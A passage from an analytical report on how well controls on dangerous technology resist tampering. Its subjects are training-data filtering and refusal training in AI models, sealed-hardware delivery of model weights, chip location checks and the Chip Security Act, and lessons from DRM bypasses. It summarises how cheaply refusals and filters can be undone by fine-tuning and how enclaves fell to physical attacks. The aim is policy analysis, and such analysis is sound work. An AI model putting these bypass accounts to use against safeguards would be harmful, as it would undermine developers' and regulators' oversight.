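Still, the comparison with an unfiltered version is unusually informative. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

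### Facts and skills

The two cases suggest that filtering works better for narrow factual knowledge than for a general skill. One reason is that specialised facts are easier to find. Text about dangerous viruses uses distinctive words and makes up a small part of the training data, so a developer can remove most of it and still have plenty left. But knowledge of how programs fail is scattered through ordinary code, bug reports and programming lessons, and a model trained without all of that text couldn't program.

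A model can also rebuild a skill more easily than a fact. A model that never saw a laboratory's measurement of how a mutation affects a virus may have no way to work it out. But a model that understands software can look for a flaw, try to exploit it, see whether that worked and try again, all within minutes. Moonshot's model seems to have become better at hacking partly because it practiced so much on other programming tasks.

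Filtering would probably do even less to prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing threats or impersonating a bank, because any model that can write a polite email has most of the ability it needs to write a fraudulent one.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. One study used small models, multiple-choice questions and filtering from the start, and the other used a huge model, practical tasks and filtering partway through. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing biology from what remains in textbooks, which would make filtering less effective for facts too. Results from O'Brien and colleagues' models can't settle this, and no comparable public test on a model near the frontier seems to exist.

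A filter also has to be right the first time. If a developer later finds that the filter missed an important set of documents, they have to retrain the model, and retraining doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### What an attacker has to pay

The strongest tamper resistance publicly shown is for factual knowledge of hazardous biology, in a small model trained on filtered data. It withstood an attack that used 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to run the training.

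The $100 is a minimum because the researchers stopped their attack there. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and repeating the entire training at the same price per token would cost about $180,000. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning probably costs between $100 and $180,000. Evaluators could narrow this wide range by testing filtered models with larger budgets and reporting the results in dollars as well as training steps.

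Refusals are much easier to remove, and owners can do it in minutes. No defence in TamperBench reliably prevented the full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. Moonshot has shown that filtering can make a model somewhat less capable of hacking, but it hasn't published how much tampering it takes to undo this.

An attacker may not need to tamper with a model's safeguards if another open-weight model already does what they want. Someone who wants a model for hacking can download DeepSeek's, which did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Filtering hazardous biology has the same limit, because it keeps the knowledge from people only while every comparable open-weight model also lacks it. One developer can't ensure that, even by keeping its own weights inside sealed hardware.

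## Secure hardware for AI chips and private models

Developers could keep a model's weights inside sealed hardware, so that customers could run the model on their own machines but not read or alter it. Similar hardware could enforce a rule about an AI chip itself, such as a limit on which countries it may operate in. In both cases, the customer owns the machine but can't access the sealed part.

### How an enclave unlocks a model

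For models, the secure hardware is usually a *protected enclave*, an area of memory and processing that the processor closes off from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. Intel sells this feature as SGX and TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, have had a similar feature since the H100.

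Suppose a hospital wants to run a company's private model on its own server.

1. The company encrypts the weights with a key, *K*, and sends the hospital the encrypted file, which is useless without *K*.
2. The server starts an enclave. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who looks at the memory sees only scrambled data.
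3. As the enclave's software loads, the processor calculates a *measurement*, *m*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. This measured start-up doesn't stop altered software from running, but it gives that software a different fingerprint.
4. The enclave creates a public key, *p*, and a matching private key that it keeps to itself. The processor then signs a statement containing *m*, *p* and a random number that the company has just sent. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement. The GPU provides a signed statement of its own.
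5. The company checks that the signatures come from genuine chips with current firmware and that *m* matches software it has approved. If so, it encrypts *K* with *p* and sends it. Only that enclave can recover *K* and decrypt the model.

The last two steps are remote attestation with a reward attached, since the hospital gets a working model only if its proof is valid.

### Private models on customers' machines

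This arrangement would make safety classifiers compulsory. An owner of an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, but here it can be part of the approved software. Removing it changes *m*, and the company then withholds *K*. The owner also can't fine-tune the model to stop refusing, because the weights are readable only inside the enclave.

The company regains some of the other powers it has over a hosted model. It can refuse to send the key to a suspended customer or for a faulty version it has withdrawn. Unlike an obfuscated program, an enclave can also keep a count of refused requests. The owner could reset the count by restarting the enclave, but each restart requires another key from the company, so the company can notice a customer who restarts it unusually often.

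The owner can still try different wordings, and the company won't see them unless the software reports them. Many customers would refuse such reports, because privacy is often their reason for running the model themselves. Since 2025, Google has let customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres, using the enclave feature on Nvidia's Blackwell chips to protect both the customer's prompts and Google's weights. Both parties therefore have a reason to keep the enclave working, unlike with game consoles.

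Enclaves are also fast enough to be practical, unlike obfuscation. In tests on the H100, they slowed large models by only a few percent. But ordinary gaming graphics cards don't have them, so encrypted delivery suits businesses with data-centre hardware better than people with laptops. Encrypted delivery also removes most of what people like about open-weight models, because researchers can't examine the weights and customers can adapt the model only in ways the company allows.

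### Rules built into AI chips

Secure hardware can also control the chip itself, whichever model it runs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a small security processor on each AI chip that would allow only approved firmware and could require a licence that has to be renewed. The report found that leading chips already had many of the necessary parts, but that those parts needed to become much more secure before anyone relied on them against a hostile owner.

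*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, examined two mechanisms that might allow safer exports. Under "offline licensing", a chip could do only a set amount of computing before it needed a new licence. The owner could load the licence without an internet connection, much like the signed permission for an offline DNA synthesizer. The "fixed set" design would give a chip fast connections only to a preset group of other chips, so a buyer couldn't combine thousands of them into a machine for training frontier models.

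*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip to check the chip's work against a set of rules, and enclosing both in a tamper-resistant case. One rule might block training runs above a certain size unless the developer has permission. The parties to an agreement could update the rules together after the sale, without replacing the hardware.

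No chip maker seems to sell an AI chip with usage limits or expiring licences of this kind. The closest precedent is a gaming card that Nvidia began selling in February 2021. It was meant to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave some cards for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on some machines, and by May 2022 miners could download a program that restored full speed. The limiter had Doctorow's problem, because it had to detect one kind of calculation on a general-purpose chip. A licence that counts all computing avoids that problem because it applies whatever the calculation is for.

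### Location checks

A location check is simpler than a usage limit because it only has to establish roughly where a chip is. The most discussed method, which Brass and Aarne (2024) describe in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, measures how long the chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than

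*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia, but not in China, whose nearest territory is well over 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks and detours can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100.

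A valid reply shows where the key is, so the check works only if the key is still inside the chip. A missing reply is hard to interpret, since the chip may be broken, switched off or in China. But investigators would still know which customer to visit, which could help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the small US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has so few resources that stopping smuggling "has proved almost impossible".

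### The Chip Security Act

American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill originally aimed to make companies such as Nvidia build location technology into AI chips before exporting them. It has since become less specific. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, in which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose which of these to require, so it could satisfy the law without requiring location checks in any chips.

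The committee's version would give the department a year, instead of the original 180 days, to make exporters use a mechanism of this kind. Exporters would also have to report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm and any evidence of tampering. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If Congress passes this version in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

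In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", an account repeated in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, asked it to confirm his account.

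Nvidia had by then built its own location tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. ForkLog's *Nvidia to Track Chips Amid Smuggling Allegations to China* (2025) covers early reports of it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use the tool to prove their chips' identity and location to BIS. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

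Fleet Intelligence helps an honest cloud company show where its chips are, but it is less clear what it can do about a dishonest one. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia also says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, which suggests it doesn't rely on the software alone.

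The bill is close to passing. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The final text wasn't yet public on December 4, so the deadlines and options could still change.

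Even a strong version of the Act would omit most of what CNAS and RAND propose. A chip that only reports its location will still run any program anywhere. Location reporting is closer to tracing a chip after the fact than to blocking its use, and it addresses who has the chip rather than what they do with it.

### What researchers did with physical access

All of these designs rely on a chip keeping its secrets from the person who has it. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that server enclaves don't reliably do this. *Battering RAM*, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, and *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, both from a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, each reported a bypass that requires physical access to the server.

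| Research | Product families affected | Reported equipment cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the older DDR4 memory | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

An AI server with eight high-end GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the equipment needed to attack it adds almost nothing to the total cost. The attacker still needs skill and time alone with the machine. TEE.fail also recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and showed that this undermines Nvidia's GPU enclaves, which rely on the processor's attestation as well as their own. A company that receives a forged attestation could send its model's key to a machine with no working enclave.

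Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim these products prevent physical attacks. Battering RAM says that no firmware update can fix the weakness it found, so servers already in use will keep it. Better protection is possible but can limit the amount of memory covered. Intel's first enclaves, from 2015, had stronger memory protection, but it covered no more than 128 megabytes, far too little for even a small AI model.

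The makers' promise doesn't cover physical attacks, but it is reasonable for a cloud customer. A bank that rents a server worries about hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest administrator working remotely. It trusts the cloud company with physical security because the company has guards and cameras, and would lose far more business from a scandal than it could gain by opening up a server to read one bank's data.

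An embedded control is meant to stop the owner of the building, who can move the server to a workshop, work on it for months and break a few machines while learning. The makers' exception therefore covers the attack that matters most. Microsoft's Xbox team assumed that the owner would attack the console, and the original Xbox One lasted more than twelve years, so chip makers can probably do much better than current servers. But a hostile government would spend far more on breaking an AI chip than hobbyists spend on a console.

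A successful attack does more damage to encrypted delivery than to on-chip rules. Every customer receives the same model, so one owner who extracts the weights can publish them, and everyone else can then run the model on a machine without an enclave. But if each chip has its own secret, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to defeat the location check on each one separately, unless the flaw lets them do it through software.

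Current enclaves are a poor way to distribute a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands. They are more useful when the developer mainly wants to protect its business and keep ordinary customers from removing the safeguards, since a customer such as a hospital is unlikely to attack its own server.

### Sealed cases and inspections

Chip makers could also design hardware to reveal or respond to tampering. Since the 1990s IBM has sold security modules, mostly to banks, that erase their keys if someone tries to open the case. Petrie and colleagues propose something similar for AI chips. A tamper-evident case would be cheaper, but an inspector would have to examine it in person.

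An AI server is harder to seal than a bank's security module because it produces much more heat and breaks more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 58.7 percent of them, or between four and five a day, to GPU problems. Technicians need to replace faulty parts quickly. If each repair means breaking a seal, inspectors have to find one act of tampering among hundreds of legitimate repairs. A case that erases its keys by mistake could also destroy an expensive chip.

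Inspections are still quite practical at a large data centre. It uses as much electricity as a town, it is visible from the air, and there aren't many of them. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip either. If a share *q* of the chips has been altered and inspectors check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding one, whether the building holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. Finding one altered chip is enough to justify examining the rest, and the owner could lose its supply of new chips. CNAS distinguished owners who would attack a chip openly from those who would do so only if they could hide it. Inspections are most useful against the second group.

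The timing of inspections matters as much as the number of chips checked. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would let an owner move the evidence before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman doesn't claim legal expertise, but the objection requires little of it, and Congress could address the problem by requiring random visits.

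The same sampling would do very little for home computers. Inspectors who found one altered computer in a random sample of 300 homes would not learn who owns the other altered ones, and in most countries they would need a warrant for each home. A single missed computer is also enough to run a model without safeguards, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place. The graphics cards in people's homes don't have these controls, and they already run small open-weight models.

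Some dangerous uses need more hardware than a home computer but less than a large data centre. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.5 terabytes at half a byte per weight. Eleven of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold that much, and they fit in two servers in an ordinary office. Inspecting large data centres could help governments limit who trains such a model or serves it to millions of people, but it wouldn't stop a small group from running a copy it had downloaded.

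### Back doors, privacy and trust between states

The most common objection to on-chip controls is that they create a back door. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips shouldn't contain kill switches, because a hidden way to disable a chip is also useful to hackers and hostile governments. Someone who stole the signing key for such a switch might be able to disable chips used by hospitals and power companies as well as smuggled ones.

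*The Chip Security Act*, written by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in support of the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This overstates the passage it quotes, which says that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That prevents the government from using the Act to demand a kill switch but doesn't prevent a company from adding one. Still, a location check can work without being able to disable the chip, so the objection is fairly weak against the Act.

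The objection is much stronger against expiring licences. They are a kill switch by design, because whoever renews the licence can switch off the chip by declining to renew it. Designers could reduce the danger by making an unlicensed chip slow down instead of stopping, or by requiring several organisations to approve any change. CNAS argued that on-chip governance doesn't need secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and a published mechanism is easier for outsiders to test than a hidden one. But buyers would still depend on the people who issue the licences.

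Privacy depends largely on what the chip reports. A delay measurement shows only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a server, which is less than many companies already tell their suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that this kind of check doesn't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for the measurement itself, but Rehman notes that the March version lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Limiting particular kinds of training is more intrusive because something has to examine the work. Petrie and colleagues would do this inside the sealed case and report only whether the chip had followed the rules.

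Foreign governments have another reason for suspicion, since the country that designs the control may be a rival. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. A year later, when the chip bills looked likely to be added to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters of the Act reply that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because it could tell when chips went missing. That might persuade Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, but it offers nothing to China, which the checks are meant to exclude.

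An agreement between rivals would need hardware that both trust. The country using the chips would want proof that they contain no hidden switch, and its rival would want proof that nobody had altered them. Publishing the design helps rule out a hidden switch, but a Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, which makes it extremely difficult to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Instead, the two countries could rely more on inspectors from both sides to count chips and check seals. Each government would then have to let its rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar inspections of their missile sites from 1988.

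## How bypasses spread and which controls last

Some of the controls in these cases lasted less than a day before someone bypassed them, and one lasted more than twelve years.

| Control | How recognisable the forbidden thing is | Outside server | Updates or revocation | Cost of the first bypass | Cost of a copy | How long it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banknote detection | Very, because central banks print a mark on it | No | In new products | Fairly low for an expert | No public figure, probably low | Software: months. Copiers: no public date |
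| DVD | Nothing to recognise, since every film is locked | No | On future discs, but old players would stop working | A small group's skilled work | Free program | About three years |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray | Same as DVD | No | On future discs | One programmer's skilled work | Free for a copied film, usually a paid program to copy a disc | Under a year |
| Denuvo (PC games) | Nothing to recognise, since the whole game is locked | Regular checks for some games since 2026 | In later games | Long expert work on each game, until late 2025 | Free download | Under a day to many months |
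| Nintendo Switch | Very, because unapproved software lacks a valid signature | Only for online services | In new consoles only | Specialist research | An inexpensive kit | About a year |
| Xbox One | Same as Switch | Only for online services | Yes, except for the permanent start-up program | Specialist research and hardware work | Difficult hardware work on each console | Over twelve years |
| Gun-blocking in 3D printers | Poorly, because shape doesn't show purpose | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet required |
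| Screening in DNA synthesizers | Fairly well, for known sequences | Yes, under the new US policy | Yes, on the server | No published test | No published test | No published test |
| Refusal training | Depends on wording and context | No | Not for downloaded copies | Minutes, with public tools | Free download | Almost no delay today |
| Filtering biology from training data | Fairly well, by its vocabulary | No | Not for downloaded copies | Roughly $100 to $180,000 for a small model | Free, if someone shares the result | Withstood 34 chip-hours of retraining |
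| Enclaves on AI servers | Very, because altered software has a different fingerprint | Yes, to release the key | Firmware can't fix some flaws | Under $1,000 of equipment, plus expertise | Free for a leaked model, hands-on work for each chip's own secret | Researchers broke several in 2025 |

The time until the first bypass is a poor guide to how well a control works. People reportedly got past the banknote software within months, but central banks still use it two decades later because so few people try to bypass it. DVD protection took much longer to break, but after that it stopped almost nobody who wanted to copy a film.

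The cost of copying a bypass is usually more informative. The Switch and the original Xbox One had similar flaws, but only the Switch's led to an inexpensive kit. More people wanted to break into the Switch, which could also explain the difference, and eleven rows of data are too few to separate the two explanations.

How accurately a control recognises what it forbids affects who wants to remove it. Consoles can tell approved from unapproved software almost perfectly, and people still broke them. But a control that makes many mistakes also gives honest owners a reason to want it gone. The accuracy of DNA screening is somewhere between the two. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that screening partly depends on dangerous sequences still resembling entries in a database.

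### From one expert to everyone

Most of these bypasses spread in the same way. Someone with rare skills defeats the control and publishes the result. The same person or someone else turns it into a packaged bypass, which is then used by people who couldn't have done any of that work.

Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, uses the term "class break" for an attack that defeats a whole type of system at once. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens every room, and can then publish the software that makes the card. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock, by contrast, has to start again at the next door, even if the design is the same.

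The time between a public break and a bypass that anyone can use can vary widely. For DVDs there was almost no delay, because the first major public break was a program that anyone could run. On the Switch, a packaged bypass took a few months. The Xbox One's flaw is also public, but exploiting it requires hardware work that can't be distributed as a file.

With films and AI models, most people skip even the packaged bypass and download a copy that somebody else has already made.

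### The darknet paper

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, sets out a theory of why copy protection would keep failing. It uses "darknet" for any way people share copied files, including handing a disc to a friend. Today the word usually means hidden websites.

Their theory assumes that some people who receive a mass-market product will be able to copy it, that people will copy things that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link those people. If all three assumptions are true, one leak is enough to supply everyone. The theory covers products that thousands or millions of people own, not things like military secrets. It applies well to a downloadable AI model and much less well to a DNA synthesizer with a few dozen known buyers.

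Biddle and colleagues distinguished systems by whether breaking one copy helps anyone break the others, but they thought this might matter less than how quickly files travel. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if files reached everybody instantly, while weak protection would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Biddle and colleagues wanted researchers to measure how fast files spread through real networks, which fall between these extremes.

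They also listed what a sharing network needs: a source of files, a way to send them, devices that can play them, storage, and a way to search. Search was the easiest part for lawyers to attack. Napster, the first big music-sharing service, left songs on users' computers but kept the index on its own servers. It shrank after a court made it block searches.

### What happened to the predictions

The central prediction, that popular material would always leak, has held up. EFF concluded this at the start of 2007, after the first tool for copying HD DVDs appeared, and the later history of discs and PC games gives little reason to disagree.

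The engineers were less successful at predicting how people would share the leaked files. They thought large central servers were a bad way to distribute illegal copies, because a single distributor is relatively easy to stop. But Ibosiola, Steer and colleagues (2018), in *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean*, found that illegal video streaming had become highly centralised, with a handful of sites and hosting networks supplying most of it. Copyright owners got the material removed after 84 percent of their notices, but they sent notices about only small parts of the system. Streaming still accounted for 97.3 percent of visits for pirated television in 2025, according to *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) by the anti-piracy company MUSO.

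The engineers also expected that if the law shut down global file-sharing networks, people would go back to sharing within groups of friends. A few enthusiasts who belonged to many groups would carry files between them. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging service Telegram, found something similar. Channels that promoted others linked to about six on average, while a few "super-channels" linked to more than 23. But Telegram channels can serve strangers as easily as friends, and the law never shut down global sharing, so the prediction hasn't really been tested.

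Biddle and colleagues were most confident that watermark detectors, which would make a player or computer refuse copied material, would fail. They called such schemes "doomed to failure" because the detectors would typically share a secret key, which would soon leak, and people would keep the outdated hardware for years. Customers would also prefer a device without a detector, because it could do more. Congress never passed the bill they had in mind, which would have made copy protection compulsory in digital devices.

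However, manufacturers have kept banknote detection, which relies on similar technology, in their products for decades. The technical objections may well apply to it too, but the commercial objection doesn't, because hardly any customers want to copy money.

The engineers advised the entertainment industry to compete with piracy on "convenience and low cost" instead of adding more security. They thought a shop would probably earn more from unprotected songs than protected ones. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* tested this by comparing albums from the four major record companies, which removed copy protection at different times. Digital sales rose by 10 percent.

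Legal streaming made a bigger difference. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, found that Spotify reduced music piracy but also reduced paid downloads by about one for every 137 streams. Those 137 streams earned the industry about 96 cents and the lost download would have earned 82 cents, so revenue stayed roughly the same.

MUSO counted 185.6 billion visits to piracy sites in 2025, 14.2 percent fewer than the year before. Visits for music fell by 40.3 percent, but those for television fell by only 13.8 percent. MUSO attributes the smaller fall in television partly to programmes being scattered across competing services. Visits for films fell by 30.9 percent, partly because the 2023 Hollywood strikes left fewer new films to pirate, so legal services don't explain the whole decline. These figures are only a rough guide, since one visit can mean a single episode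 or an entire music collection.

*Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, Djail and Wajsman, 2024) also found less piracy where legal services were strong and well known, especially for films and television. This correlation doesn't prove that the legal services caused the difference. Piracy had been flat since the end of 2021, at about 10.2 visits per internet user per month. An update to the report (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) gives 9.2 for the following year.

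People could still copy songs as easily as before, but fewer did. The engineers were only partly right about protection, though, because the big streaming services still lock their files. Customers seem to tolerate these locks because they rarely notice them.

A company can use the same approach for some people who want an AI model that refuses less, for example by giving security teams a vetted service. But nobody can offer a legal alternative to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

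### How much a packaged bypass changes

Suppose a share *s* of would-be misusers can break a control alone, and a share *p* of the rest find a packaged bypass they can use. The control then stops

(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)

of them. Here is an invented example with 1,000 would-be misusers, of whom 2 percent have the skill to break the control.

| Invented example | *s* | *p* | Share stopped | People who get past |
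| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before packaging | 2% | 0% | 98% | 20 |
| A packaged bypass that is hard to find or use | 2% | 8% | about 90% | about 98 |
| A free, easy packaged bypass | 2% | 80% | about 20% | about 804 |

Now suppose the maker improves the control so that only 0.2 percent of people can break it alone. Until someone packages a bypass for others to use, this cuts the number of people who get past the control from 20 to 2. But if one of those two releases a free, easy bypass, the control still stops only about 20 percent of people. Better tamper resistance helps a lot if it prevents or delays the packaged bypass or makes it harder to use, but otherwise it makes little difference.

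Doctorow similarly argues in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk* that copy protection has to do more than slow down average people, because they don't have to break it themselves. They only have to search for a copy that "someone smarter than me has extracted". In the formula, this assumes that *p* is close to 1, which is reasonable for a popular film but too pessimistic for a bypass that requires someone to open a console and fit a chip.

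The formula also assumes that everyone who can get past the control does so, and that everyone else gives up. But someone whose 3D printer won't print a gun might buy a kit instead, so the control would prevent less harm than the formula suggests.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

Stopping 90 percent of casual counterfeiters is a clear success. If 1,000 people would each have spent $500 in fake notes, the control cuts the loss from $500,000 to $50,000. Shops and banks can absorb that, and a person who gets past the control doesn't make anyone else's counterfeiting more harmful.

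The calculation is different if one success could kill many people. Suppose that 50 people a year want to start an epidemic, and that each one who gets past the control has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If *n* people get past, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Without a control, *n* is 50 and the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic is about 39 percent. A control that cuts *n* by 90 percent, to 5, lowers that chance to about 5 percent, which most people would still find intolerable. Over ten years with the control, the chance is about 39 percent, the same as in one year without it.

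Counting the 50 people in this invented example as interchangeable may make the control look better than it is. Someone who can defeat a DNA synthesizer's protection without help probably also has more of the other skills needed to make a pathogen. The control could then stop 90 percent of the people while reducing the danger by much less than 90 percent, because many of those who need a packaged bypass would fail in the laboratory anyway. Their lack of skill is less reassuring when the control is an AI model's refusals, because a capable model might supply some of the knowledge they lack.

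A packaged bypass also makes failures happen together. Schneier compares ordinary security failures to burglaries, which affect a few houses a year, and class breaks to floods, which affect the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Insurers can handle both, but floods require different planning. He adds that attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defences. A good record over several years is therefore weak evidence that a control will still work next month.

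### What slows the spread

The need for physical work on each device is probably the most reliable limit on how far a bypass spreads. Somebody has to make, ship and install a modchip for every modified console. Customs officers can seize the parts, and the shops that install them can be located. Bypassing controls on AI chips can require the same unit-by-unit work if each chip has its own secret.

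The risk of a ban from online services discourages owners who value those services from using a bypass. Revocation gives people who find a new disc key a reason to keep it private.

Legal risk mostly affects distributors. Biddle and colleagues noticed that most people on the file-sharing networks of their time downloaded files without sharing any, so a few computers supplied nearly everything and lawyers could target those. Lawsuits have since closed companies and perhaps persuaded some skilled people to stop, but they have been much less effective at removing a program once people have copied it.

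There can also be few people motivated to bypass a control, as was the case among Xbox One hobbyists. Even when millions of people want a bypass, as with Denuvo games, only a handful may be willing to develop one.

Most of these obstacles don't apply to an altered AI model. A copy needs no extra part or account, and the developer can't revoke it. Many licences allow people to modify the model and share the result, so the distributor often takes little legal risk. People also have plenty of reasons to make and share altered models, many of them harmless.

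Some things still slow the spread of altered models. The largest models need expensive hardware, and altering a model badly can make it less capable. Somebody has to alter each new model, but this is little work if one packaged bypass works on many models, much as the 2025 Denuvo bypass worked on many games. A few uploaders supply many of the altered models, which gives hosting sites some leverage.

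### When secrecy helps

Makers often try to protect a control by keeping its workings secret. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first intruder, but once somebody has seen it and told the others, they walk round it. Swire concludes that secrecy works best when attackers can't try repeatedly, learn from each attempt or share what they learn.

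Mass-market software fails all three tests because an attacker can buy several copies, ruin some of them and post the results online. A defender can respond by changing the protection, roughly as Denuvo does for each game. This doesn't work for an AI model that people have already downloaded, because they can study the same file for as long as they like.

Nobody seems to have published an explanation of the rings on banknotes until Kuhn did in 2002, years after they first appeared. By Swire's reasoning, the rings should have been a poor secret, because anyone with a colour copier could experiment cheaply and see whether each attempt had worked. But few people had looked, and a counterfeiter who worked it out had little reason to tell anyone. Secrecy probably gave central banks a few extra years, although nobody can measure how much counterfeiting it prevented. Copiers kept refusing banknotes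 after Kuhn explained the rings, so the control didn't depend entirely on the secret.

Secrecy was much less useful for DVDs. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) criticised both the short 40-bit key and the quality of the cipher. Independent cryptographers could have reported both problems before the first players went on sale. Their review might have led to a better cipher, but every player would still have contained a key.

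### When outside testing helps

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) separates how much publishing a weakness helps attackers from how much it helps defenders improve. Publication is most useful when attackers would have found the weakness anyway and many defenders need to hear about it.

DNA screening is one control that outside testing has improved. In late 2023, a team led by Microsoft began confidentially testing whether AI-redesigned toxins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. Its computer simulations indicated that many might. The team spent ten months preparing a fix and sent it to suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. It published the study in *Science* in October 2025. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that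 the updated software caught 97 percent of the redesigned sequences, though missing 3 percent matters more here than it would for banknotes.

The team also had to decide how much to publish. Some people wanted full openness so that anyone could check and extend the work, while others wanted to limit the danger. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which the biosecurity organisation IBBIS helps run a system of tiered access to the data and methods.

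Outside tests can also find false alarms, which makers have less reason to publicise. The same article on red-teaming cites a study of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 percent of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern. If a synthesizer raised false alarms at a similar rate, many owners would soon look for a bypass.

A delay before publication is useful if defenders spend it fixing the problem. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks didn't change. That evidence comes from ordinary software, whose owners usually want the fix. DNA suppliers also had good reason to install their fix, and there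 were few enough of them to contact privately.

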